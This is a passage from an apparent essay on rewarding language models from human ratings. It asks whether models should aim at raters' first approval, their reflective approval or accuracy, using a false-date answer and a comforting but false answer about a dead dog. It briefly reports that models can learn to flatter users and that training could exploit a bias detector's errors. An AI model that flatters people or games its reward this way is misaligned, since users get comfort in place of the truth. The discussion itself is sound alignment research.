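### What a model could miss if the judgment was constructed

On one view, if Omar had no standard for how much accuracy to give up for detail, a model that writes long answers hasn't departed from his standard. Ghafouri and colleagues come close to this view when they write that a model can't be aligned to values nobody measured, and that training harder on non-attitudes only fits it more closely to measurement error. *Goodhart*, an essay that closes a series on how AI could learn human values, rejects the search for "True Values". It asks researchers to explain how their preferred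 method models people, why that method is a good one, and how it compares with reasonable alternatives. Neither source concludes that all results are equally good.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) summarizes a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behavior alone. This limits what a developer can infer from a rater's choices, but the rater could still have a preference that those choices don't reveal.

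The claim that there was nothing to miss is also too broad. The lack of a standard for trading one quality against another excuses the length of the leap-year answer, but not its false date. In the earlier model of a rater who weighs accuracy against length, only the weights were unsettled. Any rater who puts any weight on accuracy should prefer an otherwise identical answer with the correct date. If hasty comparisons don't reward a language model for getting the date right, its answers lose accuracy that they could have kept without losing any detail.

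Others would make the target whatever raters approve of after they have had time and checked the responses. Omar himself may treat the later judgment as a correction. If he learns that the date is wrong, he is more likely to say "I missed that" than "my tastes have changed." Developers can also measure this target. Ghafouri and colleagues lean toward it when they warn that a health assistant may learn to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI said a model's behavior had worsened because short-term feedback was given too much weight.

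However, reflection may itself construct a preference. A rater who spends an hour on the history of the calendar may come to value detail more because of the time she put in. In the experiment with the unpleasant noise, practice didn't erase the effect of an arbitrary starting price. If two groups start with different layouts and still disagree after a week with the same facts, the layouts have led to different considered preferences, and the developer has to choose between them.

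On a third view, the target is a standard that doesn't depend on approval, such as accuracy. People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so their approval can't make an answer correct. Pope Gregory's calendar reform dates from 1582 even if every rater prefers 1592. Shapira and colleagues apply this kind of standard when they count a tilt toward false beliefs as bias, however many raters share it. They propose lowering the scores of answers that endorse such beliefs, just enough to stop training from making those answers more common. This requires reliably detecting both the false belief and the model's agreement with it, and they acknowledge that training could exploit the detector's mistakes.

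Accuracy alone doesn't determine which answer is better. Two accurate answers can differ in length, tone and emphasis, and a series of true sentences about calendars may help nobody. Someone has to decide which standards apply and how much each one counts, and the obvious way to defend that decision is to show that people would accept it on reflection.

These views lead to different judgments of particular answers. Suppose most raters pick the long leap-year answer at first, then switch to the short one after reading a note about the date. In another case, a user writes that her dog died overnight after eating chocolate, and asks whether a vet could have saved it. One answer says that nothing could have been done, while the other says gently that early treatment often works. Suppose 80 percent of raters pick the comforting answer, and 70 percent still pick it a week later, after a vet has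 explained that it is false.

| What the model should aim at | Long leap-year answer with the wrong date | Comforting answer about the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because no preference existed | No miss | No miss |
| Approval after time and checking | Miss | No miss for most raters |
| Accuracy | Miss | Miss |

There is a strong case for calling the false date a miss, because the same answer with the date corrected would be better under any weighting of accuracy and detail. When only length is in dispute, the more plausible target is what raters would approve of after reflection, and if reflection leads different groups to different preferences, there may be nothing further for the reward model to miss. The dog case is harder because raters know the answer is false and still want the model to give it, so measuring their preferences better won't settle whether it should.

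*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the finished system on held-out human judgments. New raters who work as fast as the original ones may approve the same errors, so some would need more time and access to the relevant facts. About 400 comparisons by these slower raters would estimate their preferences to within five percentage points.
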